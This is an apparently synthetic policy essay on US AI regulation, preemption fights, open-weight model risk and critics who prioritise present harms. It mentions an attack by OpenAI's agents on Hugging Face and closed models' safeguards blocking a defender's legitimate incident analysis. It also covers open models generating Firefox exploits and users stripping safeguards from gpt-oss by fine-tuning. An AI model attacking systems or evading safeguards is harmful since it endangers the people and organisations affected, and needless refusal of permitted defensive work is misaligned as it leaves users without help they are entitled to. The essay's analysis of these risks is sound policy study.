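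Anyone who wants the law to govern uses should accept at least some laws about uses. Colorado passed one in 2024, covering AI in decisions about things like jobs and loans. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both sued over it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), and the state replaced it with a milder law before any court ruled. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which CFO Dive notes lobbies for Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law in 2026. An industry that opposes rules on both models and uses isn't defending Ng's distinction between them, though a principled critic could also have found these laws badly drafted. Thierer's opposition is more consistent, because his case against precaution covers both kinds of rule.

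The dispute also reached the 2026 midterm elections. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future, a political group that wants light federal regulation, spent at least $54 million, and its rival Public First spent more than $63 million. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* lists Andreessen, his partner Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as donors to Leading the Future. Anthropic gave half of the $80 million that Public First Action raised, so the campaign for stricter rules also had industry money.

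Their most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act, who ran for Congress. Leading the Future's network spent about $8 million against him, and Public First's side spent $15 million to help him. He lost his June primary. The overall win rates are weak evidence of either group's influence. NDTV Profit counts victories for 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates and 10 of Public First's 17, but many of the 48 were running in safe seats. The candidates Leading the Future supports don't always oppose frontier rules, either. The group also backed Representative Jay Obernolte, who later sponsored the FRONTIER Act, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*.

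### The $600 billion estimate

Much of the industry's effort has gone into preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws. Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), a coalition letter to Congress, asks for temporary preemption, arguing partly that conflicting state rules threaten national security. Jordan Crenshaw of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce cites data showing that 65% of small businesses worry about the cost of conflicting state and local AI laws. That worry is reasonable for laws on hiring software or chatbots, but few small businesses will ever train a model large enough (10^26 operations) to fall under frontier AI laws.

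The largest figure in this debate comes from CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), which claims that preemption would save the federal government $600 billion through 2035. About $39 billion of this would come from cheaper contracting. CCIA assumes that AI makes workers 15% more productive and, without evidence, that uniform rules would raise its use among contractors by 20%. Multiplying the two gives a 3% saving on $1.3 trillion of contracts.

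The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue, and the error in this figure is more serious. CCIA takes a forecast from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035. It then credits the entire gain to preemption and assumes the Treasury will collect 17.3% of it. This makes sense only if AI would add nothing to GDP while state laws remained in force. CCIA itself claims only that those laws would slow adoption.

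The figure is also larger than two estimates of AI's total effect on the budget, both built on Penn Wharton's work. Kent Smetters, who directs the Penn Wharton model, put the total at about $400 billion over ten years (Concord Coalition, *The Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Using the same model's productivity forecasts, Gaudette and Moller estimate in *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget?* (2026) that AI could reduce federal debt by roughly $435 billion by 2035. They also cite a more optimistic estimate from the Budget Lab at Yale, in which AI cuts the deficit by 1.6% of GDP by 2035, or about half that after allowing for disruption to jobs, but this too covers all of AI's effects, not just preemption's share. CCIA's calculation also omits two factors that Gaudette and Moller point out, which are that companies can deduct their AI investments and that faster growth tends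 to raise interest rates. If preemption were responsible for a tenth of AI's benefits, Smetters's figure would imply savings of about $40 billion.

Six months earlier, the same economist had published an estimate of up to $269 billion in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025). That estimate also attributed all of AI's growth to preemption, but it counted the same $120 billion of extra output every year, even though the gains from faster growth would accumulate. Neither estimate applies to the FRONTIER Act, because both concern removing state AI rules in general and the bill would displace only a small group of them.

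### The preemption fight in Congress

In 2024, Thierer proposed a moratorium on state AI laws as a "learning period" for Congress. A year later, House Republicans put a ten-year version into a budget bill. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, the moratorium's backers tried to save it by renaming it a temporary pause, cutting it to five years, exempting generally applicable laws and tying it to broadband funding. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

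The moratorium's main weakness was that it offered no federal rules to replace the state laws. The New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off* makes this point in reply to Thierer and Kevin Frazier. The actual alternative to a patchwork of state laws was almost no lasting federal AI law, not the coherent national law that Thierer and Frazier had contrasted with it. Trump then tried to override state laws by executive order, with limited success.

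On June 4, 2026, Obernolte, a California Republican, and Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would require safety plans, incident reports and independent audits from the largest developers. In exchange, states would lose the power to regulate the development of AI models for three years, though they could still regulate how people use them. This split between development and use is close to the one Ng draws, except that Congress would regulate models itself. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) adds that the audit and transparency duties would also expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

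Safety advocates disagreed about the bargain. Some thought it worth accepting because it would start building a federal system of oversight, Transformer reports. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, who also co-founded Public First, said in a statement quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that it would turn the existing floor of state protection into a federal ceiling. The conservative Republican Chip Roy also objected, calling preemption a "non-starter", according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The line between development and use was also a problem. Future of Privacy Forum observes that a chatbot law may require a company to change how it trains or tests its model, which a court might treat as regulating development. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers predicted that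 the industry would use the clause this way, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

The sponsors split the draft into separate bills and introduced its safety rules on July 23 as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. The act's preemption clause covers only transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect minors, enforce general laws and regulate those who deploy or use AI.

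The FRONTIER Act would not require a license, but it would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. According to Trahan's office, a provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. If the developer challenged an order, the government would have to justify it, whereas licensing makes the developer prove its case before it can begin. The bill therefore answers much of the optimists' complaint. Its weakness, which worries pessimists, is that officials would need to recognize the danger in time.

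On November 19, after Democrats had won both houses of Congress, Trahan published a revised outline with "floor preemption". State laws more protective than the federal one would now survive (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Politico reported that Obernolte had not agreed to the change and that Trahan might go ahead without him (cited in Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

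A floor removes most of what the industry hoped to gain, because companies would still face different rules in different states. How much this matters depends on whether the rules conflict. At a December 1 panel, CCIA president Matt Schruers gave the example of laws that require age verification but limit the personal data needed to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). No company can easily satisfy both. The three frontier laws are much easier to reconcile, because a developer can meet all of their deadlines by reporting every incident within 72 hours and the most urgent within 24. For these laws, the argument from conflicting rules is weak so far, though it would become stronger if states began to dictate how developers train their models.

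None of the panelists expected a comprehensive federal law within a year. Democrats will hold 56 seats in the new Senate, four short of the 60 needed to overcome a filibuster, and Trump could still veto whatever passes. In June, when Republicans still controlled Congress, Jung (2026) wrote in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that preemption, the industry's goal, would also need votes from both parties.

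## The case for releasing model weights openly

Many opponents of SB 1047 wanted developers to keep releasing open-weight models, and many risk optimists think such releases make the world safer as well as richer. But nobody can undo a release that turns out badly, so the case for openness depends more on a low estimate of the risk than the case for most of the optimists' other proposals does.

### What optimists expect from open weights

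Anyone with suitable computers can run an open-weight model without paying its developer, which limits what companies like OpenAI and Anthropic can charge. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* reports that the European bank Revolut cut its coding costs by 90% when it moved 2,000 engineers to Chinese open-weight models. In July 2026, while the Trump administration was considering limits on such models, the startup investor Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies warned that losing the models would entrench incumbents. According to the Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea*, they cited a survey in which nearly half of responding founders used open-weight models in their products.

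Independent safety researchers need weights because they cannot examine a model's internals if they can reach it only through a company's servers. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, add that nobody can repeat an experiment on a closed model once its developer has retired it. They also point out that some research, such as tracing a model's bias to its source, also requires the training data, which developers of open-weight models often keep secret.

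Security teams can adapt an open model to their own systems and run it privately. In another July letter, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued that defenders need models comparable to the ones attackers use, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

The last argument is that open weights spread power. The developer of a closed model decides alone what the model will do and who may use it, whereas anyone can change an open one. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* treats the loss of innovation and liberty from government restrictions as a greater risk at present than any threat to security. Kapoor and colleagues doubt, however, that openness would do much about the few companies that dominate chips and computing.

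Both camps have money at stake. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* notes that most backers of the companies' letter have business interests in open models. It also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models, although OpenAI had signed the letter.

### Why the conclusion depends on the risk

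A company that catches criminals using its closed model can block their accounts, add filters or withdraw the model. It has none of these powers over copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. Losing these powers matters less if the company is unlikely to need them.

Suppose, with invented figures, that open release would bring society $10 billion more in benefits than closed release. The model might also enable an attack that costs $1 trillion, and a company that had kept the weights could prevent half of that loss by withdrawing the model in time. If *p* is the chance that the model enables such an attack, open release adds an expected loss of

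*p* × 0.5 × $1 trillion.

The expected added loss equals the $10 billion benefit when *p* is 2%. Someone who puts *p* at 0.1% expects an added loss of $0.5 billion and should favor release. Someone who puts *p* at 10% expects an added loss of $50 billion and should oppose release, even if the two agree about every benefit.

The added loss depends on the 0.5 as much as on *p*. If attackers could easily get an equally capable model elsewhere, withdrawing this one would prevent almost no harm, so the added loss would be close to zero. Much of the debate about open weights is therefore about what attackers can already do without them.

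### The marginal-risk framework

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what existing tools already allow. *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a high-level consensus that this is the right way to judge open models. Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for assessing it, and one of their worked examples is the use of AI to search software for security flaws:

1. **Identify the threat.** The analyst specifies who might misuse the model and how. Here, the attackers range from lone hackers to government agencies, and they want flaws they can exploit.
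2. **Describe the existing risk.** Attackers already had free tools that search for flaws automatically. They also need only one flaw, while defenders have to deal with all of them.
3. **Describe the existing defenses.** Defenders run the same tools on their own software, pay outsiders who report flaws, and layer their protections so that one flaw does not expose everything.
4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had successfully automated flaw-finding with an open model. They also doubted that closed models were much safer, because a company cannot easily tell a criminal looking for flaws from a security tester doing the same thing.
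5. **Ask how easily defenders can respond.** Language models had already improved a popular flaw-finding tool, and defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** The analysis assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, that they would invest in using them, and that stronger models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defense.

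They concluded that the marginal risk was low. Following the same steps, they reached the opposite conclusion about sexualized images of real people made without their consent. Open models had made these much easier for non-experts to produce, and there was no good defense in sight.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their framework and found six incomplete. Those six therefore did not demonstrate an added risk, but this does not show that the added risk is small.

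The evidence on software flaws has changed a lot since 2024. After the makers of the Firefox browser publish a security fix, users often don't receive it right away, and an attacker can study the fix to work out what was wrong. In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, found that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each (*Open-weight models*).

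Defenders have gained from AI too. Anthropic reports that its closed model Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 Firefox flaws in two weeks, 14 of them serious, and that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, shipped fixes to hundreds of millions of users. Because the model is closed, this result is only weak evidence for releasing weights openly.

There is little evidence of actual crime involving open-weight models. A security consultant told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, to help with attacks (Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026)). But RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* points out that most documented criminal use has involved closed models. This is only weak reassurance, because OpenAI and Anthropic can watch for misuse on their own servers and publish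 what they find, while nobody can monitor models running on private computers in the same way.

On this evidence, the added risk that open models pose through software flaws is no longer clearly low, at least for organizations that are slow to install updates. The framework's creators acknowledge that it does not weigh risks against benefits, cover dangers that nobody has thought of, or include scenarios in which AI itself takes control. It therefore only partly addresses the concerns of someone whose main fear is misalignment.

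### How far open models trail closed ones

The added risk depends partly on how far the best open models lag behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI measures general capability by combining results from many benchmarks into one score. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, or six if the open model had to score strictly higher than the closed model it was catching up with. The true gap may be wider, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and companies sometimes hold back their strongest closed models.

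The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking ability alone. It gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw, with five attempts at each. It also had them attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on the short tasks and just under seven months earlier on the network attack. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the second result does not show that GLM-5.2 could break into a well-protected company. The American testing office CAISI similarly found GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, comparable to a December 2025 model in general capability and to a February 2026 model in hacking.

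It is unclear whether open models are catching up. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so by its tests the lag had shrunk. Epoch's estimate of the general lag, however, had grown slightly, from three months to four, and in October Epoch put the lag in hacking at 6 to 7 months.

The gap also varies with the task. In *GLM-5.3*, the Chinese company Z.ai reports its own results for the model of that name. The model scored 84.5% on a test of finding known flaws, just ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 at 83.8%, but on a test of turning flaws into working attacks it scored 54.4 against Fable 5's 78.0. A single figure in months hides this difference, which matters because an attacker has to exploit a flaw as well as find it.

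Optimists cite the gap between open and closed models to argue that restrictions would delay the spread of AI capabilities by only a few months, as Kapoor and Narayanan did in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. An American ban would also have little effect on the leading open models, most of which come from China.

Critics of open release see the same few months as the time left before a dangerous capability becomes impossible to withdraw. Amodei argued in July that this matters most in biology, where an attacker with a capable enough model could weaponize a virus quickly but defenses would take years, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*. He opposes a general ban on open models and wants compulsory safety tests for every powerful model, open or closed. Some critics of Anthropic suspect it of protecting itself from cheaper competitors.

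The optimists' argument is strongest when it concerns one developer. If Z.ai held a model back, a rival such as Moonshot or DeepSeek might soon release a similar one, so holding back would achieve little. But if every leading open developer reasons this way, each release makes the next easier to justify, and together the releases determine how soon attackers get the capability. An agreement among the few leading developers could delay that longer than any of them could alone, though it would be hard to negotiate and even harder to enforce.

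### What Hugging Face's investigation can show

The best example of an open model helping a defender comes from July 2026. After the attack by OpenAI's agents, Hugging Face, which hosts open models, had a log of more than 17,000 events to analyze. It first tried leading closed models through their developers' servers, which meant submitting real attack commands and malicious code. The providers' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so they blocked the requests. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company instead ran the open model GLM-5.2 on its own computers. It finished the analysis in hours, when this would normally take days, and no attack data or stolen credentials left its systems.

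This single case shows that safeguards on closed models can get in a defender's way during an emergency, but not how often this happens or whether open models help defenders more than attackers overall. Hugging Face also has skilled engineers and plenty of computing power, which a school or small hospital does not. Its business depends on open models, but it said the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

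Closed developers could solve part of the problem by approving security teams in advance. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic already require organizations to register to use their most capable hacking models. Registration would prevent most mistaken refusals, but a company under attack would still have to send its credentials to someone else's servers.

Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, has said that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, calls this overstated in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. He argues that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

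### How small additions add up

A developer can train an open-weight model to refuse dangerous requests, but users can remove the refusals with further training. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI delayed its open-weight model gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety tests, but hundreds of versions without safeguards appeared after its release. Researchers are working on safeguards that resist tampering and on ways to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, but it is unclear how effective these will be, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026).

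Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI assumed that its safeguards would fail. It trained the model to be as dangerous as possible and compared the result with models that people could already use, including the open models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025)). It concluded that gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous. This is a sensible test of marginal risk, and other developers should copy it.

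However, each release raises the standard of comparison. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical knowledge for biological work. The best open and closed models on this test were within five points of estimated human expert performance. Making a pathogen takes much more than a good score on this test. But gpt-oss could be close to expert level and still add little marginal risk, because other open models had similar scores. After gpt-oss was released, the next developer could include it in the comparison.

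*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls judging each release only against existing models a "slippery slope". If each of ten releases raises the risk by a tenth over the models already available, no single release looks alarming, but the total risk ends up about 2.6 times as high. Optimists can fairly answer that defenses also improve between releases, and that withholding a model achieves nothing when an equivalent one can already be downloaded, but neither point limits the total risk. A better rule would keep the comparison with existing models and add a fixed ceiling, defined by what a model would let an attacker do, above which nobody releases the weights.

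People can also make a model more dangerous after its release. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2, and further training alone raised the score for turning flaws into attacks from 24.4 to 54.4. A skilled outsider with enough computing power could have attempted similar training on the downloaded weights of GLM-5.2, so tests of that model at release may have understated the eventual risk. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes further evaluations after release, but it would reserve the most intensive pre-release checks for open models that surpass the closed frontier. Because further training can add so much capability, developers should apply strict checks well before models reach that point.

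### Staged release

In staged release, a developer widens access step by step. Z.ai did this in August 2026, holding back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of how good it judged the model to be at finding and exploiting software flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments while Z.ai tested and strengthened its safeguards. The company also offered to scan open-source projects' code for flaws. Z.ai acknowledged that it would lose control over how people used the model once the weights were public.

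Staged release gives defenders a head start and lets the developer cancel the final step if a serious problem turns up. It also preserves most of the benefits of openness, since competitors and researchers eventually get the weights. It is therefore a reasonable compromise for models whose main danger is to software that defenders can repair.

However, if open models are four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking, a two-week delay adds only about a tenth to the time defenders have to prepare. A longer delay would help more, but a rival could release a similar model in the meantime. Developers could instead hold off on the final step until, for example, the makers of widely used software have shipped fixes for the flaws the model found. Even that would do little in biology if defenses take years to build.

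Closed developers also give access to their models in stages. In June 2026, Anthropic gave 150 more organizations access to its unreleased model Mythos so they could secure their systems (Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026)). The same day, President Trump signed his order on voluntary testing, which allows 30 days for each review. According to The Next Web, the White House's framework for these reviews reportedly does not yet cover open models, so the reviews apply only to models that a company could still withdraw after release.

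## The case for putting present harms first

Critics who think fear of catastrophe distracts officials from the harms AI already causes usually want governments to restrict AI companies more, while most opponents of pauses and licensing want fewer restrictions.

Two of the best known are Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a research paper, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. They and two colleagues wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), which argued that language models assemble plausible text without understanding it and repeat the prejudices in their training data.

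### The reply to the pause letter

The 2023 open letter calling for a pause cited that paper, and three days later Gebru and her co-authors objected in a statement from her Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023). They agreed with a few of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but complained that it addressed none of the harms already under way: companies were exploiting workers and taking people's data to build their products, synthetic media was spreading, and a few people were gaining too much power.

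They also objected that language such as the letter's "powerful digital minds" makes people trust chatbots too readily and shifts responsibility from the builders to the machine. They wanted the law to make companies disclose their training data and model designs, and answer for what their products generate. They wanted the people affected, such as migrants under automated border surveillance and gig workers, to have a say in the rules. Margaret Mitchell, another of the paper's authors, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have".

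These proposals would make it riskier to build a larger model from other people's work or to sell one that fails, but they would not stop anyone from training one.

### Documented harms and existing law

Much of the evidence for present harms comes from audits and legal cases. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. In 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he had not committed, after face recognition software matched him to a security video. In 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup sent about $25 million to criminals who had used AI to impersonate colleagues on a video call.

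Regulators have used old laws against some of these harms. In 2023, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission obtained $365,000 from iTutorGroup, a tutoring company whose hiring software automatically rejected older applicants. The same year, the Federal Trade Commission used its general power over unfair business practices to bar the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition for five years, because its stores had wrongly accused customers of shoplifting.

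Such laws help only when somebody finds out what happened. A rejected applicant rarely learns that software made the decision, which is a good reason for the disclosure rules that the critics want. Existing law also covers some of their complaints poorly. Antitrust law, for example, deals with market power but does much less about the political influence that comes with it.

### The argument in 2025 and 2026

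By 2025, concentrated power had become central to the argument. The AI Now Institute, a New York research group, argued in *Artificial Power* that the public could not hold the AI industry accountable without confronting the power of firms such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta. Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded the institute and now runs the messaging service Signal, argues that AI grew out of the surveillance business, and that a few companies could build it because they already had the data and computing power that advertising had paid for. Sarah Myers West, the institute's co-executive director, says in *Facing a Changing Industry, AI Activists Rethink Their Strategy* that the push to put AI everywhere is reshaping social, economic and political life, so people need a different way of accounting for its harms.

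In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and extinction became front-page news. Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026) responded in *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* that doomers and enthusiasts share a belief that powerful, autonomous AI is inevitable. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru accused Musk, Altman and Amodei of marketing faulty systems as superintelligent while lobbying for self-regulation to avoid liability under existing laws. According to Fakti.bg's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*, she has since objected to treating AI mainly as a matter of national security because she fears this could take decisions out of public debate.

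Some critics with similar priorities take safety more seriously than this suggests. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, separates real safety concerns from unsubstantiated claims about extinction and recommends methods from the established field of risk assessment. The advocacy group AlgorithmWatch accepts that long-term risks deserve attention but objects when superintelligence dominates the debate. Sara Hooker, an AI researcher formerly at Google, doesn't consider extinction a credible risk. In NDTV's *Extinction Not A Credible Risk*, she worries that a slowdown would let a group of large companies dictate the pace for everyone else.

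### Whether the warnings serve the companies

In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argues that when insiders warn that their products could wipe out humanity, they are really claiming that their work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment.

Warnings about AI risk would be a strange way to market AI, because they can hurt the companies' business. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* points out that the warnings encouraged politicians to call for pauses just as OpenAI and Anthropic needed fast growth to support their stock market listings. *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (Phillips, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for a bill that would permanently ban the development of superintelligent AI and temporarily pause advanced research.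 OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed SB 1047, the California bill aimed at catastrophic harm.

Gebru's accusation fits better when a company describes terrible dangers and then asks to regulate itself. But a sincere warning can still help the company that gives it, and it can also be wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor take the latter view in AI as Normal Technology's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, complaining that almost everyone assumes the people raising the alarm are either right or lying. A company's motives are not evidence of how dangerous its products are.

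The argument has also divided the political left. Phillips rejects the claim that fear of AI is only hype, and in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, Futrelle (2026) calls for fear and aggressive regulation.

### How certain the present harms are

People who put present harms first often treat three claims as one: that these harms are more certain than catastrophe, that they matter more, and that concern about catastrophe draws attention away from them. Any of these claims could be true without the others.

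Present harms are more certain than future ones in the sense that they have already happened. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the most prominent people to warn of extinction, puts its chance at 10–20%. Yet he told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess", as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports.

But lists of present harms often mix events that have happened, such as Williams's arrest, with predictions, such as mass unemployment and the collapse of public debate. In their study of podcast guests, Koçak and colleagues found that people who disagreed about AI and employment did so mainly over forecasts and causes, as did people who disagreed about extinction. Values and definitions mattered more in disagreements about AI companions. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion app Replika, cited measured reductions in loneliness.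 The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute the measurements but questioned whether comfort from an artificial partner counts as the good that people want from a relationship, a disagreement that more data would not resolve.

### Whether they matter more

In 2023, the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to that editorial, relies on the ordinary risk-management principle that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. A 1% chance of ten million deaths has the same expected toll as 100,000 certain deaths. But that calculation requires an estimate of the probability, and Hinton himself says nobody has a good one.

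An expected toll also leaves out who suffers and who is responsible. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that wealthy countries' focus on existential risk can minimize future suffering while ignoring suffering that already exists, especially in the global South. Someone wronged by a company has a claim against it whatever happens later. This is a good reason to enforce the law now, but it doesn't make catastrophe less important, since a catastrophe would very likely harm the same people.

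The stronger argument for putting present harms first is that governments know more about how to reduce them. An agency can enforce discrimination law this year and see whether companies change their software. It is much harder to tell whether a safety rule has made extinction less likely. Someone who thinks extinction risk is more serious overall could therefore still want to spend the next dollar on reducing present harms.

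### Whether fear of catastrophe crowds them out

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments that tested the distraction claim, all with preregistered hypotheses. The researchers recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. To keep the style consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*. Depending on the study, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was, and how great its impact would be.

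Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third, but had no consistent effect on concern about immediate harms. In the second study, people who read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed significance after correction for multiple tests (adjusted p = 0.051). In the larger third study, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. The unadjusted p-value for that difference implies a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to 0.4, which makes a drop as large as the one in the second study unlikely.

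*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* treats this as proof that the distraction claim is false. The experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people care less about bias or job losses, at least in the short run. But participants could give every risk a high rating, while a legislature has limited time for hearings and a regulator has to choose whom to hire. The experiments also measured reactions to a few headlines, so they cannot show how years of coverage affect the priorities of officials who write budgets.

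Narayanan and Kapoor observe that the agent attacks of summer 2026 received far less attention than Coxon's later resignation. This difference does not support the distraction claim, because his warning cannot explain why the attacks got little coverage before he resigned. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the public had little reason to care about attacks that did no known harm to ordinary people. In Gallup polls, only about half a percent of Americans name AI or technology as the country's most important problem.

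Extinction risk also does poorly at winning public support. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports a randomized trial by the Social Change Lab in March 2026, in which 3,467 British adults read about different AI harms. Extinction moved them to act least, with a score of 14 out of 100. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) likewise found that concern rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health. People who worry about catastrophe, for their part, have long suspected that taking up everyday concerns would push extinction out of legislation, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*.

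There is little direct evidence on whether work on future AI risks takes legislative time away from present harms, but one case counts against the claim that it does. In September 2024, while California was arguing over SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed 17 other bills on generative AI, several of them about deepfakes. A legislature with a shorter session might have had to choose between addressing future risks and present harms.

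### Where the money goes

Published funding figures do not show that most of the money goes to work on catastrophic risk. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has long been the largest charitable funder of work on catastrophic AI risk. Stephen McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (2023) put Open Philanthropy's AI safety spending that year at about $46 million. In February 2025, Open Philanthropy offered roughly $40 million more for technical safety research alone, to be awarded over five months.

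In October 2025, ten foundations, including MacArthur, Ford and Omidyar, announced Humanity AI, a $500 million program, planned to run five years, to make AI serve people and communities. That averages $100 million a year, about twice McAleese's figure of $46 million for Open Philanthropy. But the $500 million is a pledge that covers education and culture as well as labor and democracy, while the $46 million is what one funder spent in a single earlier year. Neither figure includes what AI companies spend on their own safety research.

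Government budgets are just as hard to sort. The UK's AI Security Institute has advertised funding of £66 million a year, or about $85 million. When ministers renamed it in February 2025, they said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, but they also gave it a team on criminal misuse, including fraud and child abuse images, so it still covers some present harms. Its American counterpart, now called CAISI, received up to $10 million for 2024. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had about $455 million that year, though only a small part of its work involves software.

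Even a large funding gap would not prove that one cause had taken money from the other. Open Philanthropy's other main causes include global health and farm animal welfare, so if it gave up on AI safety, the money might well go there instead of to research on algorithmic discrimination. The two sides may be competing less with each other than with everything else that needs money. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2019 report that estimated the cost of adequate pandemic preparedness at $1–2 per person per year in most countries. Governments did not pay it, and even after COVID they funded only a fraction of what was needed.

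### Harms that accumulate

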